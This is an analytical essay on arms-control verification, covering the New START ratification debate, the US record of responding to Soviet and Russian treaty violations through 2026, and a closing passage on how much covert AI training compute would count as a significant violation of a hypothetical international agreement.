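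Inspectors also need a clear view of what they are counting. In 2005 the State Department reported that Russian covers had sometimes kept US inspectors from confirming the number of warheads on a missile. New START let them see and measure a hard cover before Russia first used it, and let them use radiation detectors to check objects that Russia declared non-nuclear. The minority senators warned that the United States would be much less able to verify the warhead limit if Russia kept obstructing inspections.

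Finally, a count can expose cheating only if it contradicts something Russia has declared. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which supported the treaty, described the data exchange as covering the warheads on each deployed missile. By the committee's account, however, the database gave only totals for each type of missile, and inspectors learned each missile's load after they arrived at a base. Russia could therefore understate the total, admit the true loads at each base and pass every count, but those loads would eventually add up to more than the declared total. If Russia declared 300 warheads on 100 missiles but put four on each, and five bases held 20 missiles apiece, inspectors would be told of 80 warheads at each base, or 320 by the fourth. Russia could confuse the sum by changing the loads between visits, which the treaty allowed, so adding up the loads is a slower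 and less certain check than the counts.

A single mismatch would prove little, since it could be a clerical error. The committee thought inspectors might attribute a missile with too few warheads to a mistake, while extra missiles or launchers at a base would be better evidence of a violation. Bond observed that a false figure for one missile would not show that Russia had exceeded 1,550 warheads in total. The percentages in the table are therefore the chances of finding a reason to investigate. If it takes three mismatches to suggest a pattern, and 10 percent of missiles are overloaded, ten counts would find three or more only 7 percent of the time, and thirty counts would do so 59 percent of the time.

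The committee also considered what inspectors could learn if they never found a discrepancy. Inspections without discrepancies would be most convincing if Russia gave every missile of a type the same load, or loaded each one close to its maximum. The committee expected that a few years of such inspections would justify confidence that no significant cheating was going on, "unless Russia became desperate or profoundly foolish".

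### Gates's letter and the upload hedge

If a pattern might take three years to establish, warhead counts alone could not guarantee timely warning. Gates completed the argument in his letter of July 30, 2010, by asking whether the United States could detect and respond to any militarily significant Russian move beyond the limits "well before such an attempt threatened U.S. national security". Paul Nitze's definition had required a response that denied the violator the benefit. Gates's wording is a little looser, because a violator could gain something, such as bargaining power, without threatening US security.

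Gates, the Joint Chiefs and Chilton judged that Russia could not achieve militarily significant cheating or breakout. They based this on the treaty's verification rules and the strength of the US force. Submarines at sea and bombers on alert would survive however many warheads Russia had, so the United States could still strike back. Extra Russian warheads would make US missiles in silos only slightly more vulnerable, as the exchange calculation also suggests.

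If Russia tried to gain a political advantage by cheating, Gates wrote, the United States could quickly put more submarines and bombers on alert and upload warheads. The Navy planned to deploy no more than 240 submarine missiles, which left 460 of the 700 permitted delivery vehicles for bombers and single-warhead land-based missiles. Each of those counted as one warhead, leaving 1,090 of the 1,550 permitted warheads for the submarines, or between four and five per missile. START had counted the same missile, the Trident II, as carrying eight. Loading eight on all 240 would therefore add about 830 warheads without any new missiles, and New START set no limit on warheads in storage.

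In the passages that the committee quoted, Gates promised a rapid response but did not say how many weeks or months it would take. In a hypothetical case, Russia needs six months to load 500 extra warheads and the United States needs four months to load as many. If US intelligence notices after one month, the United States has five months of warning and finishes a month before Russia. If it notices only when Russia has finished, Russia has more warheads for four months. US submarines could still retaliate during that time, so Russia would gain little unless a lead in numbers brought political influence by itself.

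The upload hedge, the option of loading extra warheads onto US missiles, helps only if the United States detects the violation, but its submarines offer protection either way. The State Department's assessment, which Bond quoted, was that even large-scale cheating would leave submarines and bombers unaffected. That would be true even without inspections. The verdict on New START therefore rested at least as much on US forces as on monitoring, and it would need revising if, for example, Russia learned to track submarines at sea.

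It also relied on a future president being willing to upload warheads, perhaps on the evidence of a few ambiguous counts. Gates promised that the executive branch would raise any sign of cheating through diplomatic channels, then at higher levels, and would keep the Senate informed. The United States had the means to respond, but the old objection that it might lack the will remained.

### The case against the verdict

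Bond asked what the treaty was worth if no amount of Russian cheating would be militarily significant. Supporters replied that its main benefit was information. Feinstein cited a report that, without the treaty, intelligence agencies would have to shift satellites from watching Iraq and Afghanistan to watching Russia. Bond answered that a modest agreement to share information could provide the same benefit without cutting US forces. He was partly right, but such an agreement would have left Russia free to expand its forces. A limit also makes information more useful, because any growth beyond it is a warning.

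Bond's breakout scenario was harder to dismiss because every preparation in it was legal. START had barred Russia from testing a missile with more warheads than the treaty counted it as carrying, but New START had no such rule. Russia could deploy a missile with one warhead, test it with six and store the other five nearby. A hundred such missiles would give Russia 500 extra warheads ready to load. The minority senators made a related point about START's counting rule, which often overstated the number of warheads on missiles but capped the number they could carry.

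The Federation replied that the old method gave a precise number that was only indirectly related to the real one. It also noted that Russia had fewer launchers and kept its missiles closer to full, so the United States could add far more warheads. The committee added that Russia would have to build more missiles to gain much, and that the United States would learn of this from the 48-hour notices. Feinstein thought a breakout unlikely because Russian forces had been shrinking for a decade and Moscow could withdraw from the treaty instead. These were good answers for 2010, but the treaty was to last ten years, and they would become weaker if Russia built new missiles with room for more warheads. The minority senators said Russia had already begun to renew its forces.

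Other critics pointed to Russia's record. The Washington Times reported that Robert Joseph, a former under secretary of state for arms control, told the Foreign Relations Committee that the treaty left "significant gaps" in monitoring. Paula DeSutter, who ran the State Department's verification bureau under President George W. Bush, wrote for the Heritage Foundation that New START was much less verifiable than START. She added that cheating was more dangerous when the United States lacked strong missile defenses. In *New START: Potemkin Village Verification*, the Heritage Foundation argued that verification also needs a vigorous policy for dealing with violations, and that New START had neither.

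Supporters could reply with the State Department's July 2010 compliance report, which found that Russia had kept to START's central limits for the treaty's whole 15-year term, according to The Moscow Times (2010). Rose Gottemoeller, who had negotiated New START, told senators that most of the compliance disputes concerned how to carry out complex inspection rules, and that the two sides had settled the majority. The record therefore showed that Russia kept to the limits but sometimes obstructed inspections. The obstruction was more worrying for New START than it had been for START, because the new treaty depended more on inspections to check warheads. The worry proved justified, since inspections stopped in 2020 and Russia later refused to resume them.

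Senator John Thune noted that when Chilton supported the treaty's force levels in April 2010, he had assumed that Russia would comply. Kerry replied that the negotiators had not assumed this, which was why the treaty had verification rules. Gates's letter was a better answer, because by then Chilton had joined in a judgment about what would happen if Russia cheated.

Senator James Inhofe proposed an amendment to triple the number of inspections. With thirty warhead counts a year, inspectors would have had a 96 percent chance of exposing 10 percent cheating within one year instead of three. Kerry answered that the change would force the two governments to renegotiate the treaty, leaving the United States with no inspections for months. Getting warning two years earlier would have been worth a delay of a few months if Russia had agreed to the change, but its foreign minister had just ruled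 out new negotiations. The Senate rejected the amendment.

Inhofe also complained that inspectors now had to give 24 hours' notice, up from nine under START, which gave Russia more time to hide things. The one-hour rule against moving weapons out of a chosen base partly answers this objection.

### Deterring a violation

Because Nitze's definition leaves out deterrence, the committee also considered what a Russian leader would gain and lose by cheating. The Congressional Research Service likewise treats deterrence as part of verification. It describes a verifiable treaty as one whose provisions deter cheating, make it more complicated and expensive, or help detect it sooner.

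The committee thought Russia would gain little by cheating, because economic pressure would probably have forced it to cut its forces even without a treaty. Russia's aim in the talks was probably to stop the United States from keeping a much larger force. Russia was also below the limit on delivery vehicles, so it could openly build more missiles, and it could legally store as many warheads as it liked. The losses from cheating would include the burden of concealment and the damage from exposure, and the United States would likely upload warheads in reply.

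The earlier formula for a cheater's expected gain combines these judgments with the inspection figures. A loss (*L*) slightly more than half the gain (*G*) is enough to deter cheating if the chance of detection is 65 percent, but at 40 percent the loss must be about one and a half times the gain. The upload hedge increases *L*, and the legal alternative reduces *G* because a cheater gains only the advantage of a secret buildup over an open one.

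A drawback of this reasoning is that the treaty removes part of the motive for cheating by permitting what a cheater would want. Russia might gain the ability to add hundreds of warheads quickly without ever breaking a rule. The committee recognized that the US hedge could push Russia to develop this ability, since Moscow might want a similar reserve in case the United States broke out of the treaty.

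The committee tested its reasoning against past violations. The Soviet Union built a large radar at Krasnoyarsk in breach of the ABM Treaty, probably to avoid the cost of a permitted site. Most START disputes also seemed to be about saving money rather than hiding missiles. The Soviet biological weapons program was much more serious, but it fits the same reasoning because the chance of detection was low.

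### The conditions and the vote

The committee approved the treaty by 14 votes to 4 in September 2010. Its judgment depended on the United States giving monitoring a high priority, and it tried to ensure through its resolution of ratification that future presidents would do so. Each year from 2012, the President had to certify that Russia was complying, or explain how it was not, in addition to certifying timely warning.

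Other conditions covered how the United States would respond to a discovery. If the President concluded that Russia intended to break out, he had to inform the Senate's Foreign Relations and Armed Services Committees immediately so that they could consider whether the United States should withdraw, which required three months' notice. If a violation threatened national security, the President had to seek a meeting with Russia at the highest level, then report to the Senate on whether to stay in the treaty and how the United States would make up for the damage.

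The full Senate added further conditions, published in the Congressional Record's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010). One required the President to certify that he intended to modernize or replace US bombers, submarines and land-based missiles. This condition supported the judgment on verification, though it was not itself a verification measure. Gates's argument would hold for the life of the treaty only if US forces could still survive an attack and carry more warheads.

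The Senate approved the treaty on December 22, 2010, by 71 votes to 26, with 13 Republicans in favor. McCain had asked for annual reports on confidence in Russian compliance. The resolution required similar reports, but he voted against the treaty, as did Thune and Inhofe. Bond was absent.

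## Responding after a violation is found: the record from 1983 to 2026

In its conditions on New START, the Senate set out how future presidents should handle a Russian violation, and the Biden administration reported one in January 2023. By then Washington had spent 40 years responding to Soviet and Russian breaches of other treaties. Those cases test the last part of Paul Nitze's standard, which requires the United States to respond in time and deny the violator the benefit of the violation.

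The table covers seven cases. One of them, the charge about nuclear tests, was a mistake.

| Case | Breach began | United States learned of it | Public charge | How it ended | Judgment of military significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk radar (ABM Treaty) | By 1983 | 1983 | January 1984 | Moscow agreed in 1990 to dismantle it | Not significant for missile defense, according to Hafemeister |
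| SS-25 missile (SALT II) | Flight tests from 1983 | 1983 | "Probable" violation in 1984, violation in 1985 | Washington stopped observing SALT II in 1986; START later permitted the missile | No real assessment in the President's 1993 report, according to Hafemeister |
| Biological weapons program | 1975, when the convention took effect | Strong suspicion from 1979 | 1984 | Russian admission in 1992; doubts remained | In 1976 US officials had expected such weapons to matter little |
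| Nuclear tests above 150 kilotons | No breach shown | Suspected from seismic data | "Likely" violation, by 1987 | Washington withdrew the charge in 1990 | None, since the charge was wrong |
| 72 SS-23 missiles (INF Treaty) | Transfers before June 1988 | Early 1990 | February 1991 | The countries holding them had eliminated them by 2002 | Not serious enough to delay START |
| 9M729 missile (INF Treaty) | Flight tests from 2008 | Concerns from 2008, shared with Congress in late 2011 | July 2014 | Treaty ended in August 2019; Russia kept the missile | No "significant military advantage", according to the defense secretary in 2017 |
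| Refusal of inspections (New START) | August 2022 | At once | January 2023 | Treaty expired in February 2026 | No threat to US national security |

In the two most recent cases, officials said publicly that the breach had little military effect, but they still had to decide how to respond.

### Krasnoyarsk, the SS-25 and biological weapons

The ABM Treaty allowed large early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward, because a radar deep inland could also guide missile interceptors. In 1983 US intelligence found the Soviet Union building one at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, more than 800 kilometers from the Mongolian border and facing east across Soviet territory. Steven Pifer, a former US diplomat, described the case in congressional testimony that Brookings published in 2014. Moscow said the radar would track objects in space, but few orbits passed through its field of view.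 It had an excellent view of the route that American submarine missiles would take from the northern Pacific. To cover that route legally, the Soviets would have needed two radars in the Far East.

The Reagan administration raised the radar in the Standing Consultative Commission that fall and publicly charged a violation the following January. It later considered declaring a "material breach", which would have given it stronger grounds to leave the ABM Treaty, but did not. Meanwhile, the United States kept observing the treaty and concluded the INF Treaty. In 1989 Moscow conceded a "technical" violation, and in 1990 it agreed to dismantle the radar.

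This was the most successful response of the seven, because the Soviet Union lost what it had gained by cheating. But the circumstances were unusually favorable. Satellites could watch the construction for years, the radar would have been of little help in shooting down missiles, and Mikhail Gorbachev wanted new agreements and lower military spending. The same patience might achieve nothing with a leader who no longer valued the treaty.

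The SS-25 case ended differently, with the Soviets keeping the missile. SALT II allowed each side one new type of land-based missile, and Moscow had already used its allowance on the SS-24. When the Soviets began testing the SS-25 in 1983, they said it was only a modernized version of the older SS-13. The Reagan administration concluded that the two differed by more than the permitted 5 percent. It stopped observing SALT II in late 1986, which freed US forces from the treaty's limits but left the SS-25 in place. START later permitted the missile.

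The biological weapons program was the worst of the Soviet violations. The convention had no inspections, so US intelligence had little evidence until 1979, when an anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk raised strong suspicions. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The United States formally accused the Soviet Union of a violation in 1984, and Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted in 1992 that the program had continued. The United States had given up its own biological weapons and could not respond in kind without also breaking the convention. Verification therefore failed every part of Nitze's test, because the United States detected the program late, had no matching response it was willing to use, and so could not deny Moscow the benefit.

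### The cost of a false alarm

The dispute over the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests shows the danger of acting too quickly. Analysts had estimated Soviet yields from seismic waves and had corrected too little for the rock at the Soviet test site. Small errors in that correction have large effects. Suppose seismic magnitude rises by 0.75 for each tenfold increase in yield, and the correction is 0.2 too low. Analysts will then overestimate the yield by a factor of 10^(0.2/0.75), or about 1.85, and a legal 100-kiloton test will look like an illegal 185-kiloton one.

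Hafemeister, the State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing in 1987, writes that the geophysicists Jack Evernden and Lynn Sykes had argued for a larger correction, which later measurements supported. Officials changed their minds only after 1988, when Americans measured a Soviet test with CORRTEX, a method that uses a cable buried close to the explosion instead of distant seismic stations. He believes the administration politicized the charge to relieve pressure to join Gorbachev's call for a complete test ban. That may be true, but the even split among US agencies is also consistent with an honest disagreement about the geology.

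The mistake did limited damage because Washington did little more than accuse Moscow. If it had responded with larger tests of its own, it would have broken the limit over a violation that had not happened and given Moscow a real reason to do the same.

False alarms are hard to avoid when violations are rare. Suppose that a treaty partner breaks a limit in one year out of ten, and that monitors raise an alarm in 80 percent of those years and in 20 percent of the others. Over 100 years they would raise 8 correct alarms and 18 false ones, so about 70 percent of the alarms would be false. A government that waits for more evidence loses warning time but avoids most of these false alarms.

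Although American inspectors were working in the Soviet Union under the INF Treaty, Washington learned of 72 SS-23 missiles only when East Germany announced in early 1990 that it was eliminating its share. The legal finding was complicated because the treaty required each party to eliminate only "its" missiles, and Moscow said it had already transferred these. In 1991 the United States charged a narrow probable violation, the failure to eliminate the missiles' reentry vehicles by the agreed procedures.

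The Soviet alliance had collapsed by then, so Washington pressed the missiles' new owners. Germany and Czechoslovakia said they would destroy theirs, while Bulgaria gave conflicting answers. The administration told the Senate that it would keep pressing but that delaying START over the issue was not in the US interest. This was sensible because the 72 missiles carried only about 2 percent of the number of warheads the Soviet Union had already removed under the INF Treaty.

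### The comparison the Senate asked for

The Senate tried to make such judgments systematic in 1992, when it required the President to compare the military significance of Soviet violations with that of Soviet compliance. The condition gave the President 180 days to make the comparison, which had to cover SALT I, SALT II, and the ABM, INF and START treaties.

The executive branch's answer of March 1993, which Hafemeister considered poor scholarship, was mostly about violations. Its part on the INF Treaty had about four pages on violations and a fifth of a page each on compliance and the comparison. The executive branch also dropped the words "Military Significance of Treaty Violations" from the title the committee had given the report.

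Hafemeister compares the 1,846 missiles that the Soviet Union eliminated with six minor violations and one probable one. The minor violations included data errors that the Soviets corrected, a failure to give notice when they moved training launchers, and two SS-12 missiles at a base that should no longer have had them. The United States learned of nearly 200 of the improper transits on launchers from the Soviets' own notifications, which a government hiding a missile force would have been unlikely to send.

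Hafemeister was an interested party, since he had helped set up the demand he accused the executive branch of ignoring, but his figures support his conclusion about the INF Treaty. They are weaker evidence about arms control as a whole, because the condition did not cover the Biological Weapons Convention. Leaving out the Soviet violation of that convention, the most serious of all Soviet violations, was bound to make the record look better than it was. Past compliance is also little evidence of what a treaty partner will do after inspections end.

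### Russia's 9M729 missile

Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001, and Russia began secretly developing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, probably by the mid-2000s. Its motive was fairly clear. According to Pifer, Russian officials had complained since 2005 that the treaty bound only the United States and a few former Soviet states, while ten other countries had or were developing missiles of the same range, many of them able to reach Russia. Moscow could have withdrawn on six months' notice, but it would then have been blamed for ending the treaty, and the United States would have been free to build such missiles too. By cheating, Russia avoided both consequences as long as the missile stayed secret.

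The treaty banned only ground-launched missiles, so each side could test a naval or air-launched missile from land at any range, as long as it used a fixed launcher that served only for testing. Daniel Coats, the director of national intelligence, explained in late 2018 how Russia had used this exception, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, updated in August 2019. Russia first flew the missile well over 500 kilometers from a fixed launcher, then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometers from a mobile one. Either kind of test could have passed for a legal one, but by combining them Russia developed a banned missile that it could fire from a truck.

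Cruise missiles are also hard to judge from a few flights, because they can change direction and because the treaty defined their range as the distance they could fly before running out of fuel, which a shorter test does not show. Rose Gottemoeller, then an under secretary of state, told Congress in 2015 that the United States had known of the tests since 2008 but learned only later in the series that the missile was ground-launched.

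Some members of Congress suspected a political reason for the delay. Senators Roger Wicker and Kelly Ayotte asked whether the administration had kept quiet to protect New START, which the Senate approved in December 2010. The administration first briefed Congress in late 2011, raised the matter with Moscow in May 2013 and told NATO allies in January 2014. These dates alone don't show whether the senators' suspicion was right, but Gottemoeller's explanation fits the deception that Coats later described. It is harder to explain the year and a half between briefing Congress and raising the matter with Moscow by a lack of evidence, although the Congressional Research Service's 2018 edition of the report suggests that analysts needed data from many tests before they could be highly confident.

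The State Department announced its finding in July 2014, and President Obama wrote to President Putin proposing talks on how Russia could return to compliance. Russia denied the accusation and complained that it lacked details. The United States had withheld details from the public, although it later said it had given Moscow the test coordinates and the names of the companies involved. The treaty's Special Verification Commission met in November 2016 and December 2017 without progress. After Washington published the missile's Russian name in late 2017, Moscow admitted the missile existed but said it had flown less than 480 kilometers at its maximum range.

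The last attempt to settle the dispute came in Geneva in January 2019. According to press reports, Russia offered to display the missile if the United States would demonstrate that its missile defense launchers in Romania could not fire banned cruise missiles. The United States insisted that Russia destroy the missile, its launchers and supporting equipment. Andrea Thompson, the under secretary of state for arms control, said an inspection could not confirm how far the missile could fly. That was true of a display like the one Russia held a week later, when it showed foreign military attachés only a canister. But range depends heavily on fuel and weight, so an inspection that let experts measure the fuel tank might have narrowed the dispute.

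### Which of Nitze's conditions failed

Nitze's test begins with a militarily significant violation, and it is doubtful that this was one. Defense Secretary James Mattis wrote in early 2017 that the missile threatened US allies and forces but would not give Russia a "significant military advantage". In March 2017 General Paul Selva, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, testified that Russia had deliberately deployed the missile to threaten NATO facilities. The two judgments are compatible because Russia could already strike at such distances from the sea, as it showed in 2015 when its ships in the Caspian fired cruise missiles more than 1,500 kilometers at targets in Syria. A mobile land-based missile added to that threat and was probably harder to find.

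If Mattis was right, the violation lay outside Nitze's standard, which did not require the United States to detect it in time. The United States still did so, as the first briefings to Congress came about five years before Russia deployed the missile in December 2016.

Five years would probably have been enough for the United States to respond in kind. Before the INF Treaty, NATO decided in December 1979 to deploy new American missiles in Europe and began deploying them about four years later, in late 1983. By this rough estimate, a similar effort starting in late 2011 might have begun deployment a year before Russia did. One starting from the formal finding in July 2014 would have begun deployment about a year and a half after Russia did. The United States would have had to leave the treaty before testing or deploying such missiles. It could also have relied on the naval and air-launched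 missiles that the treaty permitted.

In the case of Russia's 9M729 missile, the United States failed to meet the standard's condition on response. For years Washington considered military and economic options but mostly relied on diplomacy. The Trump administration announced research on a US ground-launched missile only in December 2017, along with economic measures against the organizations that had made the 9M729. Congress also authorized $58 million for defenses and other ways to counter such missiles. Russia had deployed the 9M729 a year earlier.

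President Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo gave Russia 60 days to return to compliance, and Washington filed its formal notice on February 2, 2019. The treaty ended six months later, on August 2.

Pifer had argued in 2014 against leaving the treaty. He said withdrawal would free Russia to deploy openly, and Washington might take the blame. The United States had no missile of its own to deploy and probably no ally willing to host one. His prediction about allies held up fairly well, since NATO said in June 2019 that it had no intention of deploying new land-based nuclear missiles in Europe. But Pifer was writing before Russia deployed the missile, and he had allowed that deployment might justify withdrawal. US officials said they could not accept being the only side that obeyed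 the treaty.

US withdrawal from the INF Treaty ended Russia's advantage of breaking the ban while the United States was still bound by it. Russia still had the missile, however. In Fred Iklé's terms, withdrawal restored at best the legal situation that would exist without a treaty and left the military situation for later. Trump's other reason, that China was building intermediate-range missiles outside the treaty, was a better argument for withdrawal and would have applied even if Russia had complied.

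The violation had done more damage to confidence in treaties than to the military balance. Mattis warned that if the United States let it stand, it could erode the foundations of every current and future arms control agreement. Nitze's standard does not cover that kind of harm, which is closer to what James Baker had in mind when he added patterns of marginal violations to the test.

### New START without inspections

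In March 2020 Washington and Moscow agreed to pause New START inspections because of the Covid-19 pandemic. When the United States tried to resume them in August 2022, Russia declared all its facilities temporarily exempt. *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), a note in the *American Journal of International Law*, sets out the legal arguments. Russia said that American travel and visa restrictions kept its inspectors out. The State Department answered that the treaty's exemption provision covered specific problems at specific facilities and that nothing prevented Russian inspectors from coming. Russia then called off a meeting of the treaty's consultative commission four days before it was due to start. In January 2023 the United States formally found Russia in noncompliance for refusing inspections and for failing to hold the commission meeting.

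Putin announced on February 21, 2023 that Russia was suspending its participation in New START, though he promised to keep to the treaty's limits. The United States called the suspension legally invalid. It stopped sending data updates in March and routine notifications in June, describing both steps as reversible countermeasures. This response matched the violation more closely than any response to the INF violation had, because the main thing Russia gained by refusing inspections was secrecy, and Washington withheld the same kind of information in return. The United States still voluntarily published its force totals in May.

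Russia's last declaration, for September 2022, listed 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. Ordinary maintenance could have put Russia over. Warheads stop counting when their missiles leave a submarine for a long overhaul and count again when the missiles return, so one missile returning with four warheads would have brought the total to 1,553.

In its annual compliance report for 2022, the State Department could not determine that Russia had stayed within the warhead limit all year, but it thought Russia was probably below the limit at the end of December. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the department did not consider any excess earlier in the year militarily significant. The department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) stated with high confidence that Russia had not gone far over the limits in 2024, but said that Russia was probably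 close to the warhead limit for much of the year and may have exceeded it "by a small number" at times. The department called this a serious compliance concern, but found no threat to US national security and no dangerous strategic imbalance.

That finding also mattered because the Senate's resolution required the President to seek a meeting with Russia at the highest level, and to report on whether to stay in the treaty, only if noncompliance threatened national security. An administration that wanted to keep the treaty therefore had a reason to judge the threat to be low, although the evidence supported the finding.

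The main evidence was a 2012 joint study by the Defense Department and the Director of National Intelligence. The study concluded that no plausible expansion of Russia's strategic nuclear forces, even through cheating or breakout, would give Moscow a militarily significant advantage, mainly because some US missile submarines are always at sea. Korda (2023), of the Federation of American Scientists, quotes the study at length in *If Arms Control Collapses, US and Russian Strategic Nuclear Arsenals Could Double* and estimates how many warheads each side could add to its existing missiles.

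| | Before loading more warheads | After loading more warheads | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian land-based missiles | 834 | 1,197 | 363 |
| Russian submarine missiles | 640 | 832 | 192 |
| US land-based missiles, including 50 reloaded silos | 400 | 950 | 550 |
| US submarine missiles | about 960 | 1,920 | about 960 |

Russia could add about 555 warheads to its missiles and the United States about 1,510. The Russian figure fits the "many hundreds" that William Perry called potentially significant in the 1990s, but the American one is nearly three times as large. Both sides could also load hundreds of weapons onto bombers fairly quickly.

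Critics thought the State Department was too confident. In *The Death of the New START Treaty* (2023), Mark Schneider of the National Institute for Public Policy called its reassurance about Russia's numbers "little more than wishful thinking". The department gave this criticism some support by acknowledging that satellites cannot supply everything that declarations and inspections did. The Deep Cuts Commission's *The Uncertain Future of New START* (2023) sensibly predicted that each side would keep counting the other's missiles, launchers and bombers with fairly high confidence, but would become less sure about warheads over time.

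The more serious weakness in the reassurance is that the 2012 study considered Russian cheating when China's arsenal was still small. By 2024 the Defense Department thought China might have more than 1,000 operational warheads by 2030, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026). US submarines at sea would still survive and could retaliate, but a president who wanted enough surviving warheads to deter both Russia and China at once could tolerate less Russian cheating than the study allowed.

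### After expiry

In September 2025 Putin offered to keep observing New START's limits after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. On February 5, 2026, the day it expired, Trump wrote that the United States should negotiate a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead of extending the old one. Russia said six days later that it would stay within the limits as long as Washington did. Axios had reported that the two governments were close to such an arrangement, but on February 17 Christopher Yeaw, a senior State Department official, said he knew of none, according to RFE/RL.

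Gottemoeller warned Congress around that time that if the United States began expanding its deployed force, Russia could add warheads faster, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. Korda's figures are consistent with her warning, because they measure how many warheads each side could eventually add, while she was describing how fast Russia could add them. Korda expected the American increase on missiles to take months, partly because submarines would have to return to port in turn. Russia could have a lead during that time. Robert Gates had addressed that situation in a 2010 letter by pointing to the survivability of US submarines.

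By December 2026 the United States was still not negotiating with Russia or China, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping had met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen on November 19 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Daryl Kimball, who heads the association, pointed out that their countries had held such a dialogue with Britain and France since 2010 without tangible results on arms control. He proposed that all five freeze the size of their nuclear forces and add no warheads to existing missiles and bombers. Satellites could check a freeze on missiles and bombers reasonably well, but checking the pledge on warheads would require inspections like those that stopped in 2020.

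No treaty now limits US and Russian long-range nuclear forces, so neither country would break a limit by adding warheads. New START's ban on interfering with the other side's satellites and other national technical means has also expired. Some experts have suggested that the two governments make a political commitment not to interfere with those systems, which would protect each side's main remaining source of warning.

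## Choosing the amount of AI compute that would count as a significant violation

Governments have never agreed to limit the training of AI systems, so there is no compliance record to study. Several groups have drafted such an agreement, however, and most of the drafts would have states either ban training runs that use more than a set amount of computing power or require developers to declare them. An assessor applying Nitze's test to one of these drafts would first ask how large a secret violation would have to be to matter.

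### What the agreement would limit

Developers train an AI model by adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, using huge amounts of data. The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, it takes. A run of 10^24 FLOP is a trillion trillion operations. A compute threshold is the total above which an agreement's rules apply. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that negotiators could also set a threshold as a speed, in FLOP per second. This would limit how many chips anyone may connect, whatever they use them for.

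AI chips vary widely in power, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and about twice as many on the less precise 8-bit numbers that some newer training uses. At the 16-bit rate, 10,000 H100s running at half their top speed for 100 days would perform about 4 × 10^25 operations (FLOP). *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research organization Epoch AI, estimated that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, more than four times as many as a year earlier.

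An agreement would limit compute because nobody can reliably measure what AI systems can do, though limiting those capabilities directly would make more sense. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* explains that even developers struggle to verify many properties of their own models. Chips are easier to track because they are physical objects that need electricity and cooling, and one company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced ones. Governments can also withhold chips through export controls, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms. The drawback is that compute is only a stand-in for the real danger. SALT's negotiators made a similar compromise when they capped silos, which satellites could count, and left warheads uncapped.

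Some AI rules have used compute thresholds. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. A 2023 US executive order required reports on large training runs until a new administration revoked it in January 2025. Ansari (2026) found in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that these rules depended on figures that developers reported themselves, with no independent technical check. The thresholds determine only who must report or take precautions. No government has said how much secret computing it could tolerate under an international agreement.

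### Three ways to measure a violation

A government could judge a violation by the size of a single secret training run, for example by treating any undeclared run above 10^26 FLOP as significant. Epoch AI dates the first model above that level to February 2025, when xAI released Grok 3. This measure uses the same unit as the treaty's limit, so it is easy to write down and argue about. In *Proving the Negative*, Mark Daley (2026), the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, also defends it as a near-term target for monitors. He writes that a large run is "a reasonably visible industrial event" because it needs chips, power and coordination, and it can leave evidence before the model is finished.

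The weakness of this measure is that a single run is only part of the work of developing a model. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into experiments and other research rather than final training runs. The final run can even shrink while models improve. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* says that OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. A cheater could therefore keep every run below the significant size and still make a lot of progress.

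A government could instead ask what share of the other side's compute is hidden, which covers experiments and the running of finished models as well as training. For example, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, in breach of US export controls. The report implies that China also had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories, so the smuggled share would be about a third at the median estimate of 660,000, but could be from a fifth to more than half. The share is also uncertain because nobody outside China knows the country's total compute, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains.

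A fixed share also represents more chips every year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the new AI computing capacity sold each quarter was doubling about every nine months. In one branch of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, a covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, only 0.25 percent of the world's roughly 200 million. The plan seeks declarations covering about 99 percent of the world's AI compute, according to Friedman's critique, *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. If the other 1 percent stayed hidden, it would come to 2 million H100-equivalents, more than OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Harold Brown doubted that a president could defend a similar 1 percent gap in monitoring bomb material.

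The third measure is how many months a secret program would move a country ahead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped at their present levels, a secret Chinese program that gained six months would therefore erase the American lead. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the best model with publicly available weights, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber capabilities.

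Of the three measures, this one comes closest to Nitze's standard, because it describes the benefit that a response would have to deny. A government can also compare months of lead directly with the months it would need to respond. The difficulty is converting chips into months. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. On that trend, a secret run *k* times as large as the largest legal one would be ahead by

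12 × ln *k* / ln 5 months

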